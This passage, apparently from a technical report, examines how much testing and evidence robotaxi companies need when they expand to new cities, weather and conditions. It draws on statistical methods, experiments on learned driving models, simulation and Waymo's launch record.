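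*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a related model to a favourable case, a car that has driven through the winter in one city and continues into the summer. In the paper's example, difficult scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. This time the assessor also has a separate belief about the car's safety in summer. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, the first 1,000 winter ones raise the guaranteed confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. Few extensions will be this easy, so a conservative assessor will probably need more than eight scenarios from the old domain to replace one from the new.

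These calculations also assume that the car and its surroundings stay constant within each city or season. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list by one of the researchers behind this work, concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong. It defends the calculations as a check on overconfidence, since a company's evidence is certainly too weak for real conditions if it would be too weak even when nothing changed.

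### Expanding in stages

Nobody can drive hundreds of millions of miles before opening a service, so companies start small and expand as their record grows. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider this practice, which they call confidence bootstrapping, inevitable and argue for limiting the risk at each stage. Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the method guarantees a minimum chance of operating without a failure for a limited future period.

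As a simplified example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car will never cause a death in its present ODD, but has no idea how dangerous it is if that belief is wrong. Before any driving, the chance of getting through the next stage without a death is at least 90%. After $n$ miles without a death, this minimum rises to about 97% for the next $n$ miles and 99.6% for the next $n/10$, because a very dangerous car would probably have caused a death already. A fleet can therefore grow in proportion to the miles it has driven without a death, and never take a very large risk in one step.

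This justifies more miles in the same ODD with the same software. When the company enters a new city, it has no record there, so the next stage should be short again unless there is good reason to count the old miles. Staged expansion also differs from testing in that passengers and pedestrians in the early stages bear the risk while the company collects its evidence.

Every method that separates or transfers evidence needs detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad describe a log for a safety monitor that can interrupt the car's driving. One part of the ODD in their example is daytime city driving on dry roads, at intersections with signals, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. The log must also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, so someone has to work out what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened. They show that logging only the number of failures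 can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously. More detailed logs take more work, which a count of miles doesn't measure.

### Conditions nobody has met yet

So far, each stratum has been a known part of the ODD. A wider ODD also brings kinds of events that nobody has listed and so nobody can test on purpose, but statisticians can still estimate how often such events will occur.

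The Good-Turing estimate dates from work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a company records 10,000 unusual events and 40 kinds occur only once among them, there is about a 0.4% chance that the next one will be of a new kind.

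The estimate comes from imagining that any one of the 10,000 events had come last. That event would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 40 of the 10,000. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case squared error at about 0.6 divided by the number of events, which for 10,000 events means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. With only 40 kinds seen once, the error is probably nearer 0.1 points.

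Even a 0.4% chance that an unusual event is of a new kind can be too high to meet the safety target. Suppose a car meets one unusual event per mile, and one in 100,000 events of a new kind ends in a death. New kinds alone would then cause four deaths per 100 million miles, almost four times the rate for human drivers in 2013.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. The company will soon have seen everything if "pedestrian in the road" is one kind, but it may never finish if a pedestrian with an umbrella at dusk is a separate kind. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows the effect with 113,767 generated driving segments, or about 1,100 hours. Under one coarse classification, one class was left to find after 59,409 segments. Under the full classification, the segments covered 26% of the classes, and 3,702 were still unseen. The unseen classes were presumably among the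 rarest, so this does not mean that the next segment had a 74% chance of being new.

One example of a kind may also be too few to train or test a driver on it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. It uses recordings of human movement from wearable sensors, not driving data. With a very fine classification, about 95% of the movements a device would meet belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. A company that reports a low chance of new events should therefore also publish its list of kinds.

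### How fast new kinds run out

The amount of driving needed to assure a wider ODD depends on how common its unfamiliar events are. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats finding the scenario categories as a coupon collector's problem, like buying packets of cards until the set is complete. The aim is to record enough scenarios to have a chosen level of confidence that every category above some minimum frequency has been seen.

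For a single category, the zero-failure rule applies again. If the category occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, 30,000 scenarios give a 95% chance of seeing it. Finding all of 1,000 such categories takes only about 99,000 scenarios, because the same recording can be searched for all of them. If a new city adds more categories and none is very rare, finding them takes few extra scenarios.

The position is much worse if each new group of kinds is rarer than the last. In many collections, from words in books to species in a forest, the number of kinds found grows as a power of the sample size:

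$$K(n) = c\,n^{\alpha}$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that have to be measured. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, finding twice as many kinds takes four times the miles, and finding ten times as many takes a hundred times the miles. Halving the rate at which new kinds appear also takes four times the miles. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, finding twice as many kinds takes about ten times the miles. Driving may not follow such a curve, and a company would need its own event records to find out.

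A new city also makes the old Good-Turing estimate unreliable, because events there come from a different mix. The company can easily measure the difference. If 30 of the first 1,000 unusual events in the new city are of kinds absent from the old record, the chance that the next unusual event there is of a kind missing from that record is about 3%, compared with 0.4% at home. If the figure is still 0.4%, the new city has added little that is unfamiliar, even if it looks very different on a map.

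### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman (2018) argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at NASA, that finding and fixing surprises on the road may never make a car safe enough. The talk compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. Each drives a billion test miles, and the engineers fix every surprise they see.

Two hypothetical self-driving cars each start out meeting a surprise they can't handle about once per million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. Its engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. Its engineers see only about 1% of these, so fixing every kind they see raises the average distance between surprises from one million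 miles to just 1.01 million.

This is a heavy tail, in which each surprise is rare but surprises as a whole are common. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that cars will have to both cope with novelty and detect when something surprising is happening. If the tail is heavy, widening an ODD can add many dangers that no realistic test programme would find.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide, and comparing the two cars does not settle which is more realistic. A company could find out well before the billionth mile by counting how many surprises are of kinds seen only once. After 100 million miles, both cars will have met about 100 surprises, but those of kinds seen only once will make up about 37 of the first car's and nearly all of the second's. Only companies have the records needed for this count.

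### Can a learned driver handle what it has never met?

The heavy-tail argument depends on the assumption that an unfamiliar event is dangerous until engineers have changed the system to handle it. A driver that learns general rules may not need a separate fix for each kind of event. People brake for a sofa on the freeway without having practised on sofas, and a network trained on many other obstacles might do the same. New kinds of event could then keep appearing forever without adding much risk.

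Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, doubts that machine-learned drivers do this as well as people. Ordinary things can combine in ways that change what the car should do. For example, someone resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may want to cross, but someone holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably directing traffic, and the car has to wait until the sign turns. A network may recognise people, poles and signs reliably and still get this wrong. Companies now use remote assistants for such cases, but the car must first detect that it needs help, and Koopman considers learned systems prone to overconfidence in unfamiliar situations.

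However, part of Koopman's case is true by definition. The article defines an edge case as anything with too few examples in the training data, and says that any mistake without an equipment fault must have involved one. By that reasoning, no observation could show a car with working equipment failing in a familiar situation. For a fair test, researchers have to decide which kinds of situation are unfamiliar before anyone sees how the car performs.

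Pal and colleagues supply an equation that shows what to measure. If $B$ is the share of events from poorly covered kinds, the car's overall accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = (1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{covered}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{poorly covered}}$$

This is a ceiling on accuracy, as they call it, only if the car does worse on the poorly covered kinds of event. If the two accuracies are equal, $B$ drops out and the heavy tail does not lower accuracy. Suppose instead that 0.4% of events are unfamiliar, and that the car fails once in a million familiar events but once in a thousand unfamiliar ones. Then the unfamiliar events cause about four times as many failures as the familiar ones.

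To measure the gap, engineers could remove whole kinds of event from the training data, such as every scene with a horse or a hand-held sign, and test the car on those events. They would also need to test a second version trained with those events included, because rare events may be harder even for a car that has seen them. If both versions fail equally often, novelty has not made the first version worse. Repeating the experiment with networks of different sizes would show whether a larger model reduces the evidence that a wider ODD needs.

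The engineers should report results for each kind of event as well as the average, because good results with horses could hide bad ones with signs. The zero-failure rule also applies here, so a car must handle about 3,000 unfamiliar events without a failure to show at 95% confidence that it fails in no more than one in a thousand. Showing a rate of no more than one in a million takes about three million events, and such events are scarce on real roads.

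## Experiments: how well learned drivers cope with new places and weather

Researchers have run parts of that experiment by leaving a city or a kind of weather out of a model's training data, then comparing its scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The drop in score is an indirect measure of assurance effort, because if a model drives just as well in a city it has never seen, more of the old evidence probably applies there. But two models with the same score could need very different amounts of testing to prove that they drive that well.

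### From Boston to Singapore

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on driving in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The planner received the road layout and the positions of nearby vehicles, but no camera images. It learned by imitating human drivers in 3,200 recorded nine-second scenes, eight hours in all. The test was closed-loop, meaning the planner controlled simulated cars and its actions changed what happened next. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal in time.

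The planner trained on Boston scenes succeeded in 42% of runs in Singapore. Its most common fault was leaving the road, which it did in 36% of runs. A planner trained the same way on Singapore scenes succeeded in only 55%, so learning to drive from eight hours of examples caused much of the trouble.

Wang and colleagues then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Copies of the Boston planner practised in it against each other, a method called self-play, for 72 hours of processor time. The best versions succeeded in 87% to 94% of runs, although none had trained on recordings of people driving in Singapore. Similar practice on Boston's streets helped much less, so the improvement depended partly on the local map.

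This suggests that adapting a driver to a new city can take little work. Proving that the adapted driver is safe takes separate work, and Wang and colleagues do not present their results as evidence of readiness for the road. About 0.7% of the adapted planner's nine-second runs still involved a collision, or one for every 21 minutes of simulated driving. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one reported crash per half-million miles. The simulated cars all used the same planner, so the figure does not predict what would happen on real streets, but it shows that a planner with a success rate above 90% can still be far from safe enough for a real service.

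SparseDrive, a camera-based model, also did worse after the same move. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an open-loop test, which compares a model's plans with what a human driver did in a recording. The model, trained only on Boston data, planned paths that differed from the human's by an average of 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. The share of plans that would have hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the model adjust itself during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy.

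Two of the Singapore districts, One-North and Queenstown, had almost the same path error, but the collision rate in One-North was more than four times as high. A single score for "Singapore" would hide this difference, so a whole city may be too large to treat as one stratum.

### Learning to drive or learning the streets

Scores in familiar cities may be misleading too, because the test scenes often come from the same streets as the training scenes. In NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how much this overlap raises scores in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They trained each model once on the standard data and once on data from regions separate from the test scenes, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither training set included these scenes,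 but the standard one usually included the same place, recorded on another drive.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. A scene that scores zero counts as a complete failure.

| Model | Score, standard training | Score, places never seen | Complete failures, standard training | Complete failures, places never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
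| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Control with no sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The standard versions' advantage came almost entirely from places on their training drives. For DiffusionDrive, the advantage was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. The standard versions of two models could draw parts of the road outside every camera's view, which they must have learned from earlier drives.

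The average scores understate the change, because complete failures roughly doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR while scores in the other scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. However, a complete failure can be minor. A plan that crosses the edge of the road by a few decimetres scores zero, as does one that hits another car.

A robotaxi company has good reason to want a car with some familiarity with the streets where it operates. But part of the car's safety record may depend on that familiarity, which is a problem if the company uses the record to argue that the car will be safe elsewhere. Before accepting the record as evidence for a new city, an assessor would want to know how the car performs on streets it has never driven.

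Researchers disagree about how large this effect is. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model there on a newer version of NAVSIM. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, both models lost about 11 points on recorded Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities.

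The two groups used different models and different tests. Löwens and colleagues tested partly on artificial views, which show what the cameras would have seen if the car had left its recorded path. A model's memory of a street may be less useful in these views. Neither group ran the same model on both tests, so it is still unclear why their results differ. For now, a company could conclude that a new city matters a lot or not at all, depending on whether it tested with recorded or artificial scenes.

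### Fog, snow and small test sets

Weather is harder to study than geography because researchers have few real examples of bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, contains only 101 images. By the zero-failure rule, a detector that handled all 101 perfectly could still fail on about 3% of such images. Researchers often get more examples by adding artificial fog or rain to clear images, but the results then depend on how realistic the effects are.

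*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measures the effect of weather directly by training detectors only on clear daytime scenes and comparing their percentage losses in performance in fog, rain, snow and darkness. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that combine vision and language on more than 13,000 questions about real scenes in bad weather, recorded by camera, lidar and radar. Existing models did consistently worse in these conditions. A model that Yan and colleagues trained on normal weather and then refined on bad weather was more robust. The benchmark tests question answering rather than driving, but a car that misreads a scene is likely to plan badly.

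Combinations of conditions are the larger problem for assurance. Knowing how much fog and how much rain a detector can handle separately doesn't show which mixtures it can handle. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) keeps the road scenes fixed and varies weather and light together, to find out how reliably a limited number of tests can map the combinations in which a detector meets its requirement. A modest number of tests may be enough if the boundary between passing and failing combinations is smooth, but if it has gaps and notches, the number could approach the thousands of combinations in the earlier snow example. The map also applies only to one detector, so the company may have to redo it after retraining.

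*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* explores adjusting the detector's confidence threshold to suit the weather, which takes less work than retraining the network. The detector reports an object only when its confidence score passes the threshold, so lowering the threshold in fog would recover some missed objects but cause more false alarms. The company still needs labelled data from each kind of weather to set each threshold, and evidence that the car can identify which kind of weather it is in.

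### More data, more places or a larger model

Scaling studies measure how performance changes with the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the computation used for training. The largest one on driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of road users, including Waymo's own car. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

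The prediction error $L$ fell with computation $C$ along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $a$ is positive, $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain however much computation they used. Some of that remainder may reflect the unpredictability of traffic, and some may come from limits in their data. The best number of parameters grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples.

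The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common situations. The study did not compare familiar cities with unfamiliar ones, so its curves are of little use for predicting performance when a service moves to a new city.

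Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, kept their training and test regions separate. They trained a camera-based planner at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and measured how far its predicted position was from the real one after three seconds. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error by less than 3%, from 0.936 m to 0.912 m. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000, though their earlier estimates had tended to be too optimistic.

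Enlarging the network from 18.4 million to 31.5 million parameters cut the data the planner needed to reach the same error from 8,192 hours to about 3,000.

More varied training data can also help more than extra data of the same kind. The clearest evidence comes from small delivery-style pavement robots, which are safer to test than cars. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained these robots on recordings from up to 153 locations and tested them in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, at sites at least 95 km from any training location. Doubling the number of training locations cut navigation failures by about 15%, while more data from the same locations soon stopped helping.

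At that rate, halving the failures takes about 19 times as many locations. Each new location helps less than the one before, which is broadly consistent with Waymo's claim that local differences shrink as it expands. Cars travel much faster than these robots and must obey traffic law, so the 15% figure may not apply to them.

Whether a new place seems to need local data depends on the measure used. When Suomela and colleagues added 25 hours of recordings from each test location, the success rate hardly changed, but the average distance before the first failure rose from 64 m to 123 m.

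The study also shows how slow physical testing is. Each version of the software attempted 30 stretches of route three times each, and the experiments took 120 hours in total to cover 125 km. Even if a version had succeeded in all 90 attempts, this would have shown with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate was no more than about 3%.

The evidence about variety in car data is weaker. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports that a model trained on a mixture of two datasets showed less "surprise" on scenes from Miami and Austin than one trained on the same number of scenes from other cities. But about three quarters of the mixture came from Miami and Austin. The paper's comparison of the mixture with a larger dataset from only those two cities rests on a single unstable training run. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End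 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) finds that the value of extra data depends on the city. Recordings from Boston and Singapore improved a planner most at first, but those from Pittsburgh were more useful once the developer had added many recordings.

None of these studies suggests that a larger model is harder to assure. In the NVIDIA study, the larger network made fewer errors and needed less data, so its developer might have fewer faults to find and fix. But none of the studies counted the tests, reviews or months needed to show that a model was safe. A company that installs a larger network has to recheck its old evidence, but so does one that retrains a network of the same size.

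### When the car's actions change the scene

Open-loop tests are easy to run because they need only recordings, but a model can score well on them without using any information about current traffic. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The altered model had the road layout and its own speed, but it could not detect the cars or pedestrians around it. It still scored 91.1 on the original NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the normal version.

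In that test, the model makes one four-second plan while the surrounding traffic replays a recording. If the human driver had already begun to brake, the car's starting speed and acceleration reveal it, and a cautious plan will usually avoid trouble for four seconds. The result was very different in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator with longer routes and more demanding traffic, where the altered model completed 9.5% of routes successfully and the normal one 30.5%.

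A company that relied on open-loop scores to approve a new city could therefore miss the failures that hurt people. Mistakes can also build up in a closed loop. A car that drifts slightly towards the kerb gets a view of the road that its training data may not include, which can make its next decision worse.

Studies disagree about whether open-loop improvements carry over to closed-loop driving. Naumann and colleagues tested their planners on two simulated highways with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving at about 1 km, after 256 hours of training data, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the performance of a planner that imitated human drivers levelled off in closed-loop simulation after about 20,000 training scenes.

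In contrast, Waymo's closed-loop failures kept falling as training computation increased. This may be because its planner worked from a processed description of the scene, while NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated images that may have looked different from the real ones in its training data. Waymo also defined failure differently, counting any run in which the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so some of the improvement may have been in pace rather than safety.

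Success rates also don't show how severe the failures are. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares driving methods trained in one simulated town and tested in four others. The method with the highest success rate, 14.3%, collided at an average of about 11 km/h. DriveVLM-RL succeeded in only 5.8% of runs, but its collisions averaged about 5 km/h.

An average error can hide poor performance in uncommon conditions. About 5% of NVIDIA's data came from roads with snow or ice, so doubling the error on those roads would raise the overall error by only about 5%.

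### Replacing road miles with simulated ones

Since real driving produces so few dangerous events, developers use simulation to create more of them. To estimate a real crash rate from such tests, they have to correct for having made danger artificially common. This method is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash probability after $n$ runs is

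$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one of every 10,000 encounters, and a self-driving car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. The self-driving car then crashes in one of every million encounters. A developer would have to simulate 100 million ordinary encounters to see about 100 crashes, which would be enough to estimate the crash probability to within about 10%.

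If the simulator makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs, 20,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each counts as only (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000 of a crash, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 20,000, which is again one in a million, but with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Feng and colleagues developed this approach further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves at the moments most likely to cause a crash, then combined these vehicles with a real self-driving car on test tracks. They reported that the method made safety evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

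If such a reduction applied everywhere, the hundreds of millions of miles required by the statistical theory would shrink to a manageable number. But the calculation depends on its inputs, and a new domain can change all of them. If drivers in the next city brake hard five times as often, the estimate will be five times too low, and more simulated runs will not correct it. The company has to measure the local frequency of hard braking in real traffic. That takes far less driving than counting crashes, because hard braking in this example is 100 times as common as the crashes it causes.

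The company also has to check how the car responds to each event. A simulator validated on dry roads may give the wrong braking distance in snow, or produce lidar returns that are too clean. The estimate also leaves out any situation the simulator never produces, even if it is the main danger in the new city.

Newer simulators can at least produce a much wider range of situations. Waymo (2026) describes a learned simulator, or "world model", built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of other road users, partly through written instructions. They have simulated snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and an elephant in the road. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a test, so Waymo could try its software on roads its cars have never visited.

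This could reduce the work of looking for failures in a new domain. It helps less with estimating risk, because a simulated elephant shows how the car reacts to one but not how often it will meet one. Genie 3 learned about the world from video, which contains no lidar data, and Waymo trained the new system to add it. Waymo's announcement does not compare simulated results with real ones.

Simulators are likely to improve as they get larger. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found in more than 200 training runs that the error of models that generate driving video falls predictably with more training and more parameters. A model with 9 billion parameters came within 3.6% of its predicted error. But the error is an average over the validation video, so a model with a small error could still generate snow badly if snow is rare in the data. As with a new version of the driver,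 the developer of a new version of the simulator also has to decide which of the old comparisons with real driving still apply.

With simulators that reconstruct real streets, the work added by each new place is easier to see. Poh and colleagues say it takes about one to two hours to reconstruct one NAVSIM scene. A thousand scenes from a new city would therefore take 1,000 to 2,000 hours of processing, which a company can spread over many computers. Engineers still need cars on the real streets to check that the reconstructed ones produce the same driving. Crashes are too rare to compare, so engineers have to use common outcomes such as hard braking and detection distance, then argue that a simulator that gets these right will also get crashes right.

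## The expansion record: time, testing and money per city

By mid-September 2026 Waymo was carrying the public without a driver in 15 US metropolitan areas. If evidence from earlier cities carries over well, each new city should take less time than the last. Waymo's opening dates are the longest public record for checking this, but they measure assurance effort only in elapsed months, which include time spent waiting for permits, vehicles and depots. They don't show how many people worked on a launch or how many cities those people were preparing at once.

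### From first test to first rider

Waymo enters a city in stages. First people drive the cars, then the cars drive themselves with a specialist at the wheel, then they run with nobody at the wheel (usually carrying employees), and finally they carry the public.

| Metro area | Testing began | Driverless operation began | Public driverless rides began | Driverless to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
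| Phoenix | 2016 | Late 2017 | October 2020 | About 3 years |
| San Francisco | 2009 | March 2022 | August 2023 (paid) | About 17 months |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | Early 2023 | March 2024 | About a year |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | About a year |
| Atlanta | 2024 | By June 2025 | June 2025 | Unclear |
| Miami | 2025 | November 18, 2025 | January 2026 | About 2 months |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 2025 | After November 18, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | Under 14 weeks |
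| Nashville | 2025 | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Unclear |
| Denver | September 2025 | July 2026 | September 1, 2026 | Under 8 weeks |
| San Diego, Tampa | 2025 | July 2026 or soon after | September 1, 2026 | Under 8 weeks |
| Las Vegas | 2025 | July 2026 | September 14, 2026 | Under 10 weeks |

The early dates are the least exact. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's weekly rides in Phoenix were already driverless in early 2020, months before the service opened to everyone. It also reports that Waymo had driven in more than 25 cities by September 2020, so the company may have driven in a city before the table's start date for testing there.

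For the later cities, the intervals are mostly upper limits. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (November 2025) announced that driverless operation would start in Miami that day and in four more cities over the following weeks. *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities* (Korosec, 2026) reports that those four launched publicly on February 24. Waymo's *From the road* (July 2026) said that Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would "soon" go driverless. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Las Vegas did so on the day of that announcement.

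The driverless stage before public rides has therefore shrunk from about three years to about two months, but the whole process has shrunk less. Denver residents had seen the cars since September 2025 (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*), so the city took a year from the first tests to the first riders.

Most people still have to wait after public rides begin, because Waymo first invites riders from a list and later opens the app to everyone. Dallas, Houston and San Antonio all started public rides on the same day. Opening the app to everyone then took 161 days in Dallas, as Waymo announced in August, 177 in Houston and 232 in San Antonio. It took only 43 days in San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's October announcement. This last stage mainly adds riders to an ODD already in use, so it probably depends more on the number of cars than on new evidence about the streets.

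### Why the city counts differ

Quartz (2026) lists 11 areas with public service in July 2026. The three launches announced in Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) brought the total to 14, and Las Vegas made it 15. Herger (2026) counts 15 areas before the Las Vegas launch, in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, and 16 in a post on that launch. Herger may be splitting an area that Waymo treats as one, such as the San Francisco Bay Area.

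Much larger totals include cities where Waymo has only announced plans. Waymo's June 2026 list of locations has 32 names, including Tokyo and London. That total matches Chuang's count of 11 cities in service, Denver, and 20 more on the way. Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) mentions a later plan for Munich.

A city on any of these lists may also be only partly covered. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) points out that Waymo's service doesn't reach all of any city, let alone its suburbs. In Las Vegas, service began around the main Strip, according to Chen's *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (2026). The number of cities is therefore a poor measure of the ODD's breadth. It rose by one when Waymo opened a small part of Las Vegas but didn't change when Waymo added freeways in San Francisco,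 which widened the ODD at least as much.

### How Waymo decides that a city is ready

Webb and colleagues give the most detailed public account of Waymo's method. Waymo makes a formal readiness decision before it uses new software, makes a major hardware change, removes the specialist from the car or significantly expands the ODD. A new city and a new release can therefore trigger the same kind of decision, although the work behind each may differ greatly. In their example, a car approved for residential streets with 25 mph limits may need a different analysis before it drives among mixed speeds and traffic. They say Waymo does its most detailed analysis before removing the specialist.

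For driving behaviour, the evidence comes from three kinds of work:

- Hazard analysis, early in the design.
- Scenario tests, covering the skills the car needs in that ODD. One set has thousands of simulated emergencies in which the car must brake or swerve at once. Waymo compares the result with a model of a human driver, whose reaction time and braking come from recordings of real driving.
- Simulated deployments, which estimate how the system would perform if Waymo removed the specialist. Engineers can replay old recordings with the new software, or run the new software on real roads and simulate only the moments after a specialist takes over.

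The last of these is especially useful in a new city. Suppose a specialist in Denver takes the wheel because a van is pulling out. Engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise and how the van's driver would probably have reacted, then estimate whether a crash would have followed and how severe it would have been. Adding up these cases gives an estimated crash rate for driverless service in Denver before that service begins. The estimate depends on the model of the van's driver, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that predicting other road users adds uncertainty.

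They also acknowledge that human crash data is hard to break down by the conditions in a particular ODD. Waymo has to do this because it sets different performance criteria for different ODDs.

Waymo doesn't publish its scenarios or passing marks, so outsiders can't check whether Denver had to meet the same standard as Phoenix. The company has published more since 2020, including a September 2026 safety update that says the system goes through a formal safety review before deployment and links to a paper with the acceptance criteria. But the criteria don't show how much work Waymo did to meet them in each city.

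### Are the cities becoming more alike?

In *Safe, Routine, Ready*, Waymo describes a shorter routine for new cities. It compares the car's driving with "a proven baseline", looks for local characteristics that cause trouble, and refines the software where necessary. Waymo says these characteristics are "becoming fewer with every city". If that is right, the cost of assuring a new city should be falling.

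This is Waymo's own statement, and the company has not published a count of local differences for any city. It also doesn't explain what the baseline is, though performance in an established city would be a natural choice.

A baseline comparison can be quick for common events. Suppose the cars brake hard once per 1,000 miles in Phoenix. Over 100,000 supervised miles in a new city, engineers would expect about 100 such events, and if they saw 150 they could be confident that something was different. The same distance is far too short to compare crash rates. At one crash per 500,000 miles, they would expect 0.2 crashes if the new city were like Phoenix and 0.3 if it were 50% more dangerous. The comparison can therefore detect a local difference in driving within a few weeks, but it doesn't directly show much about the rate of serious harm.

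Waymo's claim that every city brings fewer surprises than the one before could be true even if the work never runs out. If the number of kinds of local difference grows with the square root of the number of cities, and the company drives equally far in each, the tenth city adds about 16% as many new kinds as the first did, and the twentieth still adds 11%. The decline soon becomes very slow. Outsiders would need to know how many new kinds each city added to tell this pattern apart from a list that will soon be complete.

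The choice of cities matters too. Of the ten areas that opened in 2026, three are in Texas and three in Florida. San Diego is in California, where Waymo already ran two large services, and Las Vegas is a desert city like Phoenix. These cities should bring few surprises. Denver's climate is the most clearly different, and service there opened in late summer.

Finally, a few differences between cities can be as dangerous as many. A city that differs from the others only in how its streets flood could need more work than one with twenty unfamiliar lane markings.

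### What shorter intervals can show

The dates are consistent with several explanations for the shorter intervals. Waymo may be reusing more evidence, or requiring less than it used to. It may also be doing as much work as before, but with more people or earlier.

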